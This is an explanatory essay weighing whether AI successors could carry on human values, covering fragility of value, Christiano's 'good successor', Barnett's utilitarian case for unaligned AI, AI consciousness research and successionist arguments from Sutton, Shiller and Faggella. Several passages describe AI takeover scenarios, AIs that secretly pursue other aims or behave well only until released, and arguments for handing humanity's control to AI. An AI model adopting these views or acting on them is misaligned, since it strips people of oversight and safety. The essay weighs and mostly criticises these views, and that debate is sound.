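Saving to do more good later makes sense only if the altruist eventually spends. Suppose patient altruists and agents who value only growth start with equal wealth, and both reinvest everything at 5% a year. If growth stops after a thousand years and property is secure, the altruists can devote half of all wealth to good lives from then on. If growth never stops, waiting another year always gives them 5% more to spend, so they may never start. They would then have no more effect on the world's happiness than the agents who value only growth.

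The altruists could compromise by spending a shrinking fraction of their returns, such as 10% at first, 5% after a century and 2.5% after two. Their wealth would level off at about 49% of their rivals', while the amount they spent would keep rising. So even in an endless race, they could spend something without being ruined. But nearly all wealth would go into growth forever, and no civilisation could sustain the exponential growth this calculation requires.

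Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models space colonisation that has gone on long enough for selection to determine how settlers at the front behave. They land near a star, build up resources and launch probes to other stars, each of which belongs to whoever arrives first. Eventually, the settlers at the front are those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If they could keep pace and also multiply, some could trade part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. So in the end, an average of only one probe launched from each star succeeds.

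In Hanson's model, settlers in the outward-moving wave have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. This supports Christiano's claim about patience, but the settlers use their patience to keep competing in the expansion.

Even a small loss of speed matters if space is endless. Suppose two civilisations start *d* light-years apart, and altruism makes one slower by a fraction ε. Even in the direction away from its rival, the slower civilisation stays ahead only up to a distance of about *d*/ε, and the faster one gets everything beyond that. If *d* is 10 light-years and altruism reduces speed by 1%, the limit is 1,000 light-years, well inside our galaxy. If it reduces speed by one part in a million, the limit is 10 million light-years, which includes only nearby galaxies. At one part in a trillion, the limit is 10 trillion light-years, but in an endless universe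 the altruists would still lose almost everything.

The universe's expansion is accelerating, so even light that leaves today can never reach galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light-years away. The *d*/ε formula ignores this expansion, but the margin is so large that a loss of one part in a trillion would hardly matter, whereas a loss of one part in a million would be disastrous. Instructions to build a good society later might add very little burden, since they would take up a tiny part of a probe that already has to carry engines, fuel and the designs for a whole industry.

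Altruists would use up far more resources matching locusts that burn galaxies, but in a finite universe they would not have to do it forever. About half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius. If altruists burned everything they claimed over the first four fifths of the distance and then stopped, they would still have about half of their territory left to use well.

Civilisations would also have to be able to defend the galaxies they claim. If attack is easier than defence, they will have to keep building weapons after every galaxy has been claimed, and will continue to compete over a fixed stock of resources. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if all the galaxies are eventually claimed and their owners are then at peace and secure from attack.

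Even an endless race might leave resources for other uses. Settlers too far behind the front to catch up gain nothing by hurrying, and Hanson's model allows for large regions with vast unused resources. If the settlers were altruists, they could use these resources to support good lives without slowing anyone at the front. This would not work if energy or information sent from behind could still help the front move faster, because every star would then remain useful to the race.

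According to Hanson (2008), the mix of goals among our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. That era may have to come before the first probes leave, because it would be very hard to enforce an agreement on probes already travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

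## How much of a good future depends on human values

Patience, secure borders or a world government might preserve a successor's values, but this helps only if they are worth preserving. That condition is easy to meet if many different sets of values lead to a good future. If only values very like ours do, the optimist has to show that successors would inherit ours almost intact.

### The fragility of value

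In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organization, argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morality in detail. He would welcome a galaxy of strange successors whose pleasures he could never understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone who values it shapes the future.

His reason is that human values have many parts, and losing just one can ruin the result. A mind with all our values except the dislike of repetition might find the best experience it can have and replay it forever. A mind that wants the feelings we enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are accurate, might always feel that it had just helped a friend, without having any friends. And a mind that values discovery but not experience might fill the universe with unconscious machines whose discoveries nobody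 enjoys.

Exploration is useful only up to a point, which weakens the reply that boredom evolved because it is useful and so any successful mind would have it. Suppose a mind has a million turns. On each turn it can repeat an old activity or try a new one, whose value is a random number between 0 and 1. If it decides in advance how many activities to try, it gets the highest total on average by trying about 1,400 and then repeating the best one for the remaining 998,600 turns. A mind that only wants a high total has no reason to object to this repetition, though a person would find it unbearable.

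One critic of Yudkowsky answered that competition would keep changing the environment, so minds would have to keep learning. This is plausible while competition lasts, but it only gives minds a reason to stay curious about their rivals, and they could still enjoy repeating the same experience indefinitely.

Fragility also depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a civilisation divides 100 units of resources between friendship and art, and the value is the square root of the product of the two amounts. An equal split gives the maximum, 50. A successor that cares only about friendship gives art nothing, so the value is zero. But if value is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, the same successor achieves 10 out of a possible 14.1, or 71%. Consciousness seems to work like a factor in a product, since friendship without any experience may be worth nothing. Variety is harder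 to classify, because many people would regard a universe that repeated one wonderful experience as a terrible waste but not as worthless.

The outcome also depends on how single-mindedly the successor pursues its goals. If something forces the friendship-lover to spend 40 units on art, even the product comes to 49 out of 50. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related argument that people do not need to build AI systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. This is reassuring about moderately capable AI systems that work under supervision, but less so about successors, which nobody would supervise.

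Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that the theoretical argument for fragility also applies between humans. If two people with slightly different values could both pursue their ideals to the limit, each might regard the other's ideal future as nearly worthless. If so, passing on "human values" in general would not guarantee a future that any particular person would call good.

### Tolerance as a human value

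The fragility argument can sound parochial to people who look forward to meeting alien minds. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, answers in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he shares their hope, but that it is itself a particular human value. In his parable, humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who would kill the humans for their resources if the humans were not too powerful. When the humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply, "No", "that's a you thing". Caring about the queen does not make her care about us.

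Soares uses his other parable to challenge the idea that a complicated mind must want something worthwhile. An AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows that rarely repeat a line. The shows are very complex, but they have no audience, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart. The parable shows that complexity isn't enough to make something valuable. It doesn't show how likely such an AI is, and Soares says he is stating his position more than arguing for it.

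In reply, Christiano accepted that tolerance is not automatic but disputed the assumption that an AI would care too little about humans to spare them. People care at least slightly about the preferences of other creatures, and he saw no reason to think people are so much kinder than AI models that the chance of a model caring is close to zero. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

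Yudkowsky thought it highly likely that evolved aliens would have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely that they would want a steady supply of novelty, and unlikely that they would have a sense of humour. For an AI that only wanted to make paperclips, he thought pleasure and pain only moderately likely and a desire for novelty unlikely. So even on his view, an evolved mind is more likely than an engineered one to share some of our values.

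### Christiano's good successor

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see flourish. He warned against answering out of sympathy. People who expect to like whatever AI does tend to think of it as a child that will grow up to make strange new art. He found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its own equivalent of profit.

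Sympathy also leads people to confuse whether an AI is a moral patient with whether the universe would be better if it got what it wanted. A conscious sadist is a moral patient, but we should not give it a galaxy. An unconscious machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would be an excellent successor, even though nobody could wrong it. An AI's preferences matter more for the long-run future than its own experience does, because they determine what it does with the rest of the universe. Christiano also feared that companies would build AI systems that seem more human than humans do, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a moral monster.

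He called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be at least 90% as good as an aligned AI. One reader noted that extinction might be worth more than 0, because aliens could later make good use of the space. In that case, a worthless AI that expanded and kept them out would be worse than a nuclear war that killed us all.

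Christiano illustrated a possible good successor with a thought experiment in which people simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until it produces a civilisation. Just before that civilisation reaches our level of technology, they show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated people would think much faster than we do and would not need clean air or farmland, so Christiano expected them to face less danger than us, even from any AI they built. He admitted that the plan was wildly impractical.

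His main argument for handing over control is the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us in their place. If many civilisations reach our position and all insist on building aligned AI, each with a 10% chance of dying out as a result, a tenth of them die out. If each instead gives its world to a civilisation it has simulated, and is itself given a world by another, they exchange worlds and none of them dies out.

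Selfish civilisations could exploit this arrangement by accepting a new world and keeping the old one. Christiano proposes testing each simulated civilisation and handing over control only if it would do the same for others. If one in ten passes, finding one takes ten attempts on average. He adds that civilisations have a self-interested reason to take part, because they cannot be sure whether they are running such a test or undergoing one. If a civilisation is being tested, its generosity could get it released from the simulation.

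### What an evolved history would add

Training an AI would be far easier than simulating the history of life. But the golden rule is most persuasive when the two sides are in similar positions. If a simulated civilisation comes from the same range of possible civilisations as ours, we have little reason to consider our values better than theirs, except that they are ours. Christiano thought minor differences, such as planets 10% smaller than real ones, would probably not matter. A system trained to predict text and please its raters has a very different origin, so the argument is much weaker in its case.

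Simulated evolution could also recreate the conditions that favored care and fairness, including helpless children and partners who can leave, while the creatures were not yet clever enough to fake kindness. Christiano found some force in a similar argument that an AI might learn to drop its kindness because developers keep training it as it becomes clever, whereas evolution shaped human kindness before our ancestors were very clever. He thought this would happen only if training made kindness a disadvantage.

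Soares and Rob Bensinger compared the two kinds of successor in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). They considered what would happen if a random alien species that had learned to control its own AI took over our part of the universe. Their odds imply a 46% chance of a result at least as good as filling that region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022, and about a 5% chance of something worse than an empty universe. For misaligned AI, they put 90% on a universe with little or no consciousness, 10% on a conscious but mediocre one, and almost nothing on anything better. They described these as off-the-cuff guesses, so the figures mainly show how much even pessimists about AI think an evolved origin could matter.

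Readers of Christiano's essay raised several objections. A good successor has to test its own successors before it trusts them, so we would have to predict how it would run its tests. We could not simulate this in full, because a simulated civilisation cannot use more computing power than the computer it runs on. One reader suspected that anyone who could predict aliens so well could use the same skill to align an AI. Christiano thought predicting the aliens would be easier than aligning an AI, since the experimenters could put groups of aliens in many situations and even recruit some as advisers. Aliens who guessed they were in a simulation might also behave well only until they were released. And if simulated animals can suffer, rerunning evolution would repeat the short and painful lives that worried Ng.

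Another reader argued that the idea was confused, because a civilisation that we choose for its kindness is aligned. This is partly a dispute about what "aligned" means. Christiano counts the simulated people as unaligned because they would not be trying to do what their makers want. But the reader was right that they would be good successors only because their values overlapped with ours.

How much the aliens' values need to overlap with human values is a separate question. The test checks for decency towards other civilisations, which aliens could have without any music or humour. If decency is enough for a good future, value is much less fragile than Yudkowsky claims. If it is not, the aliens could treat other civilisations well and still be poor successors to humanity.

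Christiano still preferred aligned AI, because it would leave people free to think for longer and hand over control later if they wanted to. He guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, and said that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. If alignment has a 20% chance of failing, a 25% recovery makes the expected value of the future 85% of what aligned AI would achieve, compared with 80% if unaligned AI recovered nothing.

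### The utilitarian case for unaligned AI

In 2024 Barnett questioned whether aligned AI is better than unaligned AI by the *total utilitarian* version of the welfare standard, which judges outcomes by total welfare, regardless of who has it. Alignment makes AI systems share human preferences, but total utilitarians give those preferences no special weight. Barnett argued that unaligned AI would be worse by this standard only if it were less likely to be conscious or to create conscious beings, and he found the evidence for both claims weak.

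An AI with silly goals could still enjoy achieving them. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip, if both feel satisfaction when they get what they want. He also points out that few humans are total utilitarians. When people create conscious beings other than children, they mostly do so to use them, as farmers do with chickens. Most people would rather keep a forest than replace it with a data centre full of happy minds.

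Barnett expected people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether their AI workers were conscious would then depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper, as in an unaligned economy. The aligned future might even contain less total welfare, if a small number of rich humans replaced an enormous population of poorer AIs. He concluded that, by total utilitarian standards, the value of alignment is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral, although alignment would clearly benefit people alive now.

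Critics replied that most of the future's value would come from resources deliberately used to do good, not from ordinary consumption. Suppose that resources spent on welfare for its own sake produce 1,000 times as much welfare as those spent on consumption. If humans devote 1% of their wealth to this purpose and AIs devote none, the human future is about 11 times as good as the AI one. If the AIs instead devote 2%, their future is almost twice as good as the human one. If the ratio is only 10 to 1, the human future with 1% is just 9% better than an AI future with none, and Barnett's focus on consumption is reasonable.

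The dispute is therefore largely about whether humans or AIs would be more altruistic. One critic expected people to become more altruistic if they reflected a great deal, and expected AIs to want particular outcomes in the world rather than good experiences for themselves. Christiano argued similarly in 2018 that if an AI wants some object for its own reasons, and the object happens to be conscious, we should not expect much welfare to result, because nobody is trying to produce welfare. Barnett can answer that people are not very altruistic, and that AIs trained on human writing may be at least as altruistic as they are. He makes a good case against assuming that human control would maximise welfare, but this does not show that unaligned AI would do as well.

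### Whether anyone would be conscious

Barnett's argument is strongest if consciousness arises easily. He notes that octopuses seem to be conscious, although their brains evolved separately from ours, and that most theories explain consciousness in terms of information processing that AIs could share. Soares thinks consciousness was more of an evolutionary accident. He gives odds of two or three to one against many advanced alien species being sentient, and he sees a one in four chance that his understanding of the subject contains huge mistakes.

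Soares and Bensinger argue that competence does not require conscious experience. They describe a time machine that keeps acting at random and resetting the world until it gets a preset outcome. It could achieve almost anything without thinking. But nobody can build such a machine, and minds with limited time may need abilities that bring consciousness with them, such as keeping track of their own thoughts.

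Experiments have not settled which theory of consciousness is right, even for humans. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which includes supporters of rival theories, tested two theories using brain recordings from 256 people. One theory explains consciousness by the broadcasting of information across the brain, and the other by how tightly a system's parts affect one another. The results contradicted important predictions of both.

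Researchers who study AI have instead looked for features that are important for consciousness according to several theories. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 such indicators. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. In January 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model that combines competing views about what consciousness requires. Using it, the organisation found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. Both methods are only as reliable as the theories they draw on. If consciousness depends on living tissue, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it may, an AI could have all 14 features without being conscious.

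Models' statements about themselves are weak evidence, because models learn from people who describe their feelings and developers train them in how to discuss the subject. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to get around this problem by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. This suggests that some reports depend on the model's internal state and are more than imitation. That dependence doesn't establish consciousness, since a thermostat's reading also depends on its internal state, and Lindsey did not claim to have found consciousness.

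As of 2026, nobody could say with confidence whether any AI was conscious, and a confident forecast about successors is even harder to justify. Barnett considers someone who gives unaligned AIs a 70% chance of being conscious, compared with 100% for humans. All else equal, this lowers the AIs' expected welfare by 30%, which is a modest reduction if they would be more numerous or have richer experiences. But a 30% chance that they aren't conscious is a serious risk to anyone who wants to be sure that the future contains conscious beings.

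Consciousness can also make a future worse. In a 2017 paper on the risk of vast suffering, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor noted that pain may be the simplest way to guide a creature's behaviour, since evolution relied on it so widely. A superintelligence that built worker minds might give them pain because it was the simplest method, and if it had no sympathy, it would have no reason to seek a less painful design.

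### Whether different minds would agree

Differences in starting values would matter less if intelligent beings tended to reach the same moral views once they knew enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether they would. In an earlier essay, they had argued that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people build aeroplanes because they aim to. Successors could likewise reach one of these futures by aiming for it, but they may not aim at the good or agree on what it is.

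People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With advanced technology, the first might want to turn people into permanently blissful minds with almost no preferences, which the second would consider a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and walk in different directions are still close after ten metres, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction can put them far apart.

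Disagreements about population show how large the gap could be. Imagine a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. For a total utilitarian, this world is worth 1,000. On a *critical-level* view, an extra life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 5, each of these lives counts as −4, and the world is worth −4,000. A world of a hundred people with a welfare of 9 each would be worth 900 to the total utilitarian and 400 on the critical-level view. The total utilitarian would therefore choose the larger population, while someone who holds the critical-level view would choose the smaller one and would prefer even an empty universe to the larger one.

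The record of moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. Modern people judge the past by modern values, so any course history took would look like progress to them. Some of the change came from pressure rather than insight. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups such as workers and women also won better treatment partly by demanding it. Chickens cannot demand better treatment, and neither could digital workers designed never to complain.

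MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to correct many factual and logical errors, but they doubt that this would bring people with different starting points to the same conclusion. They place more hope in compromise. If some people care mainly about the Earth and others about total welfare across the universe, the first group could keep the solar system, the second could have distant galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be, but he now puts it at 5 to 10%.

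In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street gave a deeper reason to doubt convergence. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Street argues that evolution has strongly influenced our values, and that realists have to explain how this influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, our values could be near the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If evolution favoured ancestors who grasped the truth, realists need to explain how grasping it helped them. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. Darwin supposed that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

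Some realists reply that evolution also shaped our ability to do arithmetic, which has taken us far beyond anything our ancestors needed, so moral reasoning might do the same. Others say that we know pain is bad from feeling it, without relying on an evolved opinion. But the first reply works only if we have some way to correct the starting assumptions of our moral reasoning, as we can correct our arithmetic when a bridge falls down.

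Street thinks that values depend on the attitudes of those who have them, not that nothing matters. On her view, the Ant Queen could reason perfectly and still want to lay her eggs in us. Even if realism is true, the Ant Queen might know what is right and not care. Agreement between humans and AI systems would be weak evidence that both had found something true, because the systems learned from human writing and may have inherited our mistakes. Agreement with aliens who had evolved under very different conditions would be much stronger evidence.

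### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the narrow target. The post argues that because humans will probably miss it, they should eventually give most important decisions to AIs that are better at moral philosophy and change their values in response to good arguments. Such AIs might find moral truths, if there are any. Otherwise, they could act as a parliament in which each moral theory gets votes in proportion to how many people would accept it after reflection.

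The essay sets demanding conditions for the handover. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs should have coherent preferences, be far more intelligent than people and be good at philosophy. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Barnett defends unaligned AIs, not AIs like these, so the proposal gives little support to an optimist who expects a good future even if people lose control.

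Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral theories would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a future without such guidance would achieve less than 10% of what the compromise would. The argument depends heavily on these guesses because, as with a singleton, the case for the gamble depends on how bad the alternative is. If a successful handover is worth 10 and a failed one nothing, a handover needs a chance of success above 10% to beat an unguided future worth 1, but above 50% to beat one worth 5. People could also keep control for longer while they check the AIs, which would often be better than either gamble unless delay were itself very dangerous.

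MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts apply here too. Two AIs could reason carefully from different assumptions and recommend incompatible futures. Someone would then have to decide which AI counted as wise, presumably by human standards. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if we would want something after ideal reflection, we already have a reason to want it now. That is persuasive if the reflection is recognisably ours, but less so if it belongs to a mind with a different starting point.

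### Traits worth carrying over

Nobody can write down all of human morality for a successor, so several writers have tried to name the traits that matter most. Yudkowsky's shortlist was sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thought losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these three. In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, listed what would make him content for AIs to inherit the future: consciousness, separate individuals, and something like art, science and philosophy.

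Separate individuals are the most debatable item. Friendship needs at least two people, but a single vast mind could in principle have a wonderful life. Alexander's readers also argued about art. One asked why the source of joy should matter, since nobody thinks less of a person for enjoying detective stories instead of great literature. Another replied that joy is a sign that something good is happening, so filling the universe with joy alone would be like responding to a pointing finger by making more fingers. The first reader has the better case if the standard is welfare, and the second does if it is present human values.

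Sympathy is probably the most important trait on either list, because it can make up for the lack of other traits. Successors without a sense of humour could still protect beings who enjoyed jokes, and successors who never got bored could still give variety to those who needed it. Their sympathy would have to extend beyond their own kind, unlike much of the loyalty that evolution produces. They would also need to be willing to change their minds, since even kind people have kept slaves and seen nothing wrong with it. But sympathy can preserve only the tastes of those who exist, so if everyone who cared about music had died, kind successors might never learn that anything was missing.

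## Whether successors could make up for the loss of humanity

Suppose the successors are conscious and kind, and their lives go better than most human lives do now, but no people are left. The replacement step of the optimistic argument claims that such a civilisation would make up for the loss of humanity. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or desirable for AI to replace humanity, and some of its supporters think we should work towards this.

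Successionists often treat three claims as one: that succession will happen, that it would be good, and that we should bring it about. Each claim needs its own support. Everyone alive today will die, but that does not make their deaths good. It might be good if a miser's fortune went to a hospital, but that would not entitle the hospital to rob him.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

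Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, gave a four-part argument in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
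4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

The first premise matters because a united humanity could decide not to build superintelligence. The premise is true today, but succession is inevitable only if people remain divided until superintelligence arrives. Countries that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But AI is far more profitable than those chemicals were, so that agreement is only weak evidence that a similar one is possible for AI.

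The fourth premise is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people do not run most countries. It is more plausible if the gap between superintelligence and us is like the gap between us and chimpanzees. Even then, AI systems that faithfully served their owners would leave the owners in power.

The four premises also don't imply that people will disappear. Sutton goes further in remarks quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession. Concluding that people will disappear would require another premise, that the new powers would leave no room for us.

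Some people who build AI also think they have no choice. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI lab who did not want an AI to rule humanity permanently but thought nobody could now prevent superintelligence. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, Teslo also told The New York Times that some builders want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. This supports Sutton's first premise by showing how hard it is for competitors to stop separately. But if many competitors would welcome a way to stop together, the outcome still depends on whether someone provides one.

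### From inevitability to value

According to the abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI*, AI may be "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and if so, we should embrace it with courage and pride. This inference needs the premise that the universe's big steps are good. The Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, for example, but few people would say we should be proud of that.

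Being favored by natural selection does not make a successor more valuable than humanity, as Bostrom's example of a plague shows. If a germ killed everyone, it would have been fitter than we were under those conditions, because fitness is just success at surviving and reproducing. It would be absurd to conclude that the germ was worth more than its victims. Likewise, if an AI displaced us because it needed less energy and copied itself faster, that would show only that it was fitter. Its worth would depend on what its life was like and how it treated others.

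Sutton was more careful in the interview. He said that succession could turn out well or badly, people should try to make the future good, and change should be voluntary. He encouraged people to think positively about it partly because he considers the present "pretty bad". Patel answered that even someone who disliked the tsar had reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring.

Sutton also thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or strangers to be horrified by, but our choice won't change what they do. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so kinship alone is no reason to feel comfortable about handing over power. This seems right, and it applies equally to Hanson's claim that AI systems are our descendants.

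If succession were inevitable, people could still affect when and how it happened. A delay from 2050 to 2500 would allow 18 more human generations, at 25 years each.

### From replication to design

Sutton describes the rise of AI as a shift from *replication* to *design*. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Someone who understands a mind they have designed can change it in new ways and much faster, and designed minds could design others. Sutton ranks this shift with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life.

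If he is right, we can infer less from natural selection about what the first successors will be like. Optimists cannot infer from humans that successors will care for others, because human care evolved through kinship, helpless infancy and repeated dealings, and a designed mind might have none of these in its past. Nor can pessimists infer from animal conflict that successors will fight. Animals fight over mates and territory because their ancestors gained by it, and a designer could leave those urges out.

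However, design only changes where new variants come from. Bostrom's outsourcers choose every change to themselves deliberately, and competition still selects among the outsourcers. The shift to design therefore does little to weaken predictions about how centuries of competition would change successors.

Today's AI systems also don't fit Sutton's idea of design, which requires that someone understand how the designed thing works. Engineers design a training method, which sets billions of numbers that nobody chose. Sutton expects future systems to keep learning from their own experience, as children do, and this would take them even further from anything their makers planned.

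### Shiller's argument for replacement

Sutton mostly makes a prediction, but the philosopher Derek Shiller recommends that humanity arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for this from four premises.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
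2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human flaws, such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
3. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than ours, and would use resources more efficiently.
4. We should give future generations much better lives whenever this would cost us relatively little, even if it changes who will exist.

Shiller assumes the first two and concentrates on the fourth, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. His defence starts from harm to future people. Suppose a government can either save fuel or burn it. Each policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will eventually exist depending on which one the government chooses. If it saves the fuel, a billion people will have a welfare of 10 each, whereas if it burns the fuel, a different billion will have 5 each. None of the second billion can complain that burning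 the fuel made them worse off, because they would not otherwise exist.

Most people still think that burning the fuel would be wrong. Shiller infers that our duty must concern the level of well-being rather than particular people. But then it is hard to see why we would have a duty not to lower the level from 10 to 5 but no reason to raise it from 10 to 20. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if we had to avoid the harm and could not count the good.

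Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity could shrink over several generations, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that dying out in this way would be the "good and decent" thing for our species to do, not that anyone has a duty to take part or should lose the right to have children.

He also answers two objections about human flaws. Some people think imperfection gives life depth, but he replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them. Others would rather use medicine to improve people. He thinks building new beings will probably be easier than repairing old ones, and that human bodies will still need a lot of food and space.

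Shiller's argument is valuable because it shows what a critic has to deny. Someone who rejects the conclusion only because they think machines can't be conscious would have to accept it if machines turned out to be conscious. But the fourth premise applies only when the sacrifice we make is comparatively small, and Shiller measures that sacrifice mainly by how comfortable the last generations would be. If the end of humanity is itself a great loss to people alive now, the premise may not apply.

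The case for complete extinction is also weaker than the case for a smaller population. Suppose all of the Earth's resources would produce 100 units of welfare if people used them and 1,000 if artificial beings did. If people kept 1% of the resources, the total would be 1 + 990 = 991, which is less than 1% below the maximum. Shiller accepts that keeping a token number of people in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal, so his argument supports a large transfer of resources but hardly requires extinction.

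Shiller also considers it about as plausible that artificial beings should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt his premises. He acknowledges that a sceptic could take his whole argument as evidence that at least one of those premises is false.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts The Trajectory, wants people to build a "worthy successor", by which he means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. He held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel attended it for the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

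In his talk there, Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further and create kinds of value we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

But humanity could pass the flame to AI without dying out, so Faggella must assume that humanity would get in the way, perhaps by using resources that AI could use better or by insisting on control. Because an unconscious successor would put out the flame for good, he also needs a reliable test of whether an AI is conscious, which nobody has.

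Samuel found that the guests' opinions varied somewhat. Some wanted to improve our species or merge it with machines. A researcher from one of the large AI companies was content for humans not to survive, because AIs had trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, so the idea has reached the leading labs, but we can't tell from the guest list how common it is there.

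Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to the claim that the universe would prefer a better species, because the universe has no preferences. It is less effective against the claim that the successors' lives would be valuable to the successors themselves.

### Change, coexistence, handover and killing

The moral objections to replacement depend on how it happens. People might alter themselves and their children little by little until nobody was human by today's standards. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery, who opposes replacement, accepts an extremely gradual version of this if each generation endorses the next. No generation would then be displaced by strangers. Our ape ancestors became human in a similar way, and it would be odd to describe that as humans wiping them out.

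Many people who reject successionism want something like this, but much faster. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label obscures how many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to replace our species, as long as they are transformed versions of us. This might not satisfy Panickssery. One biologist at Faggella's symposium hoped to merge people with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. Everyone else would be in much the same position as if machines had replaced them.

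Successors could also coexist with people, controlling most of the future while people continue to live among them or apart from them. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses a post in which Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers thought he wanted machines to replace humanity, but AI could also go to the stars while people stayed on Earth. With coexistence, humanity would not be replaced, but people would still lose power and might later lose their safety.

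In a voluntary handover, people choose to give up control or stop having children. It is hard to say whose consent would be enough. A majority vote would bind those who voted against it, and later generations could not vote.

Selection also works against voluntary extinction. Suppose 99% of eight billion people decide to have no children, while the other 80 million have enough to grow by 1% a year. The population would return to eight billion in about 460 years (ln 100 ÷ 0.01), and most of its members would come from families that had refused to die out. Shiller's plan would therefore need almost everyone to agree in every generation. Otherwise someone would have to pressure those who refused, and the extinction would no longer be voluntary.

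### What we owe to living people

A better future most clearly fails to justify replacement when the replacement involves killing. If someone painlessly killed a man and created two happier people, total welfare might rise, but the killing would still be murder. Living people have a claim not to be killed or deprived of what they need to live, and possible people have no claim to be created at the expense of the living.

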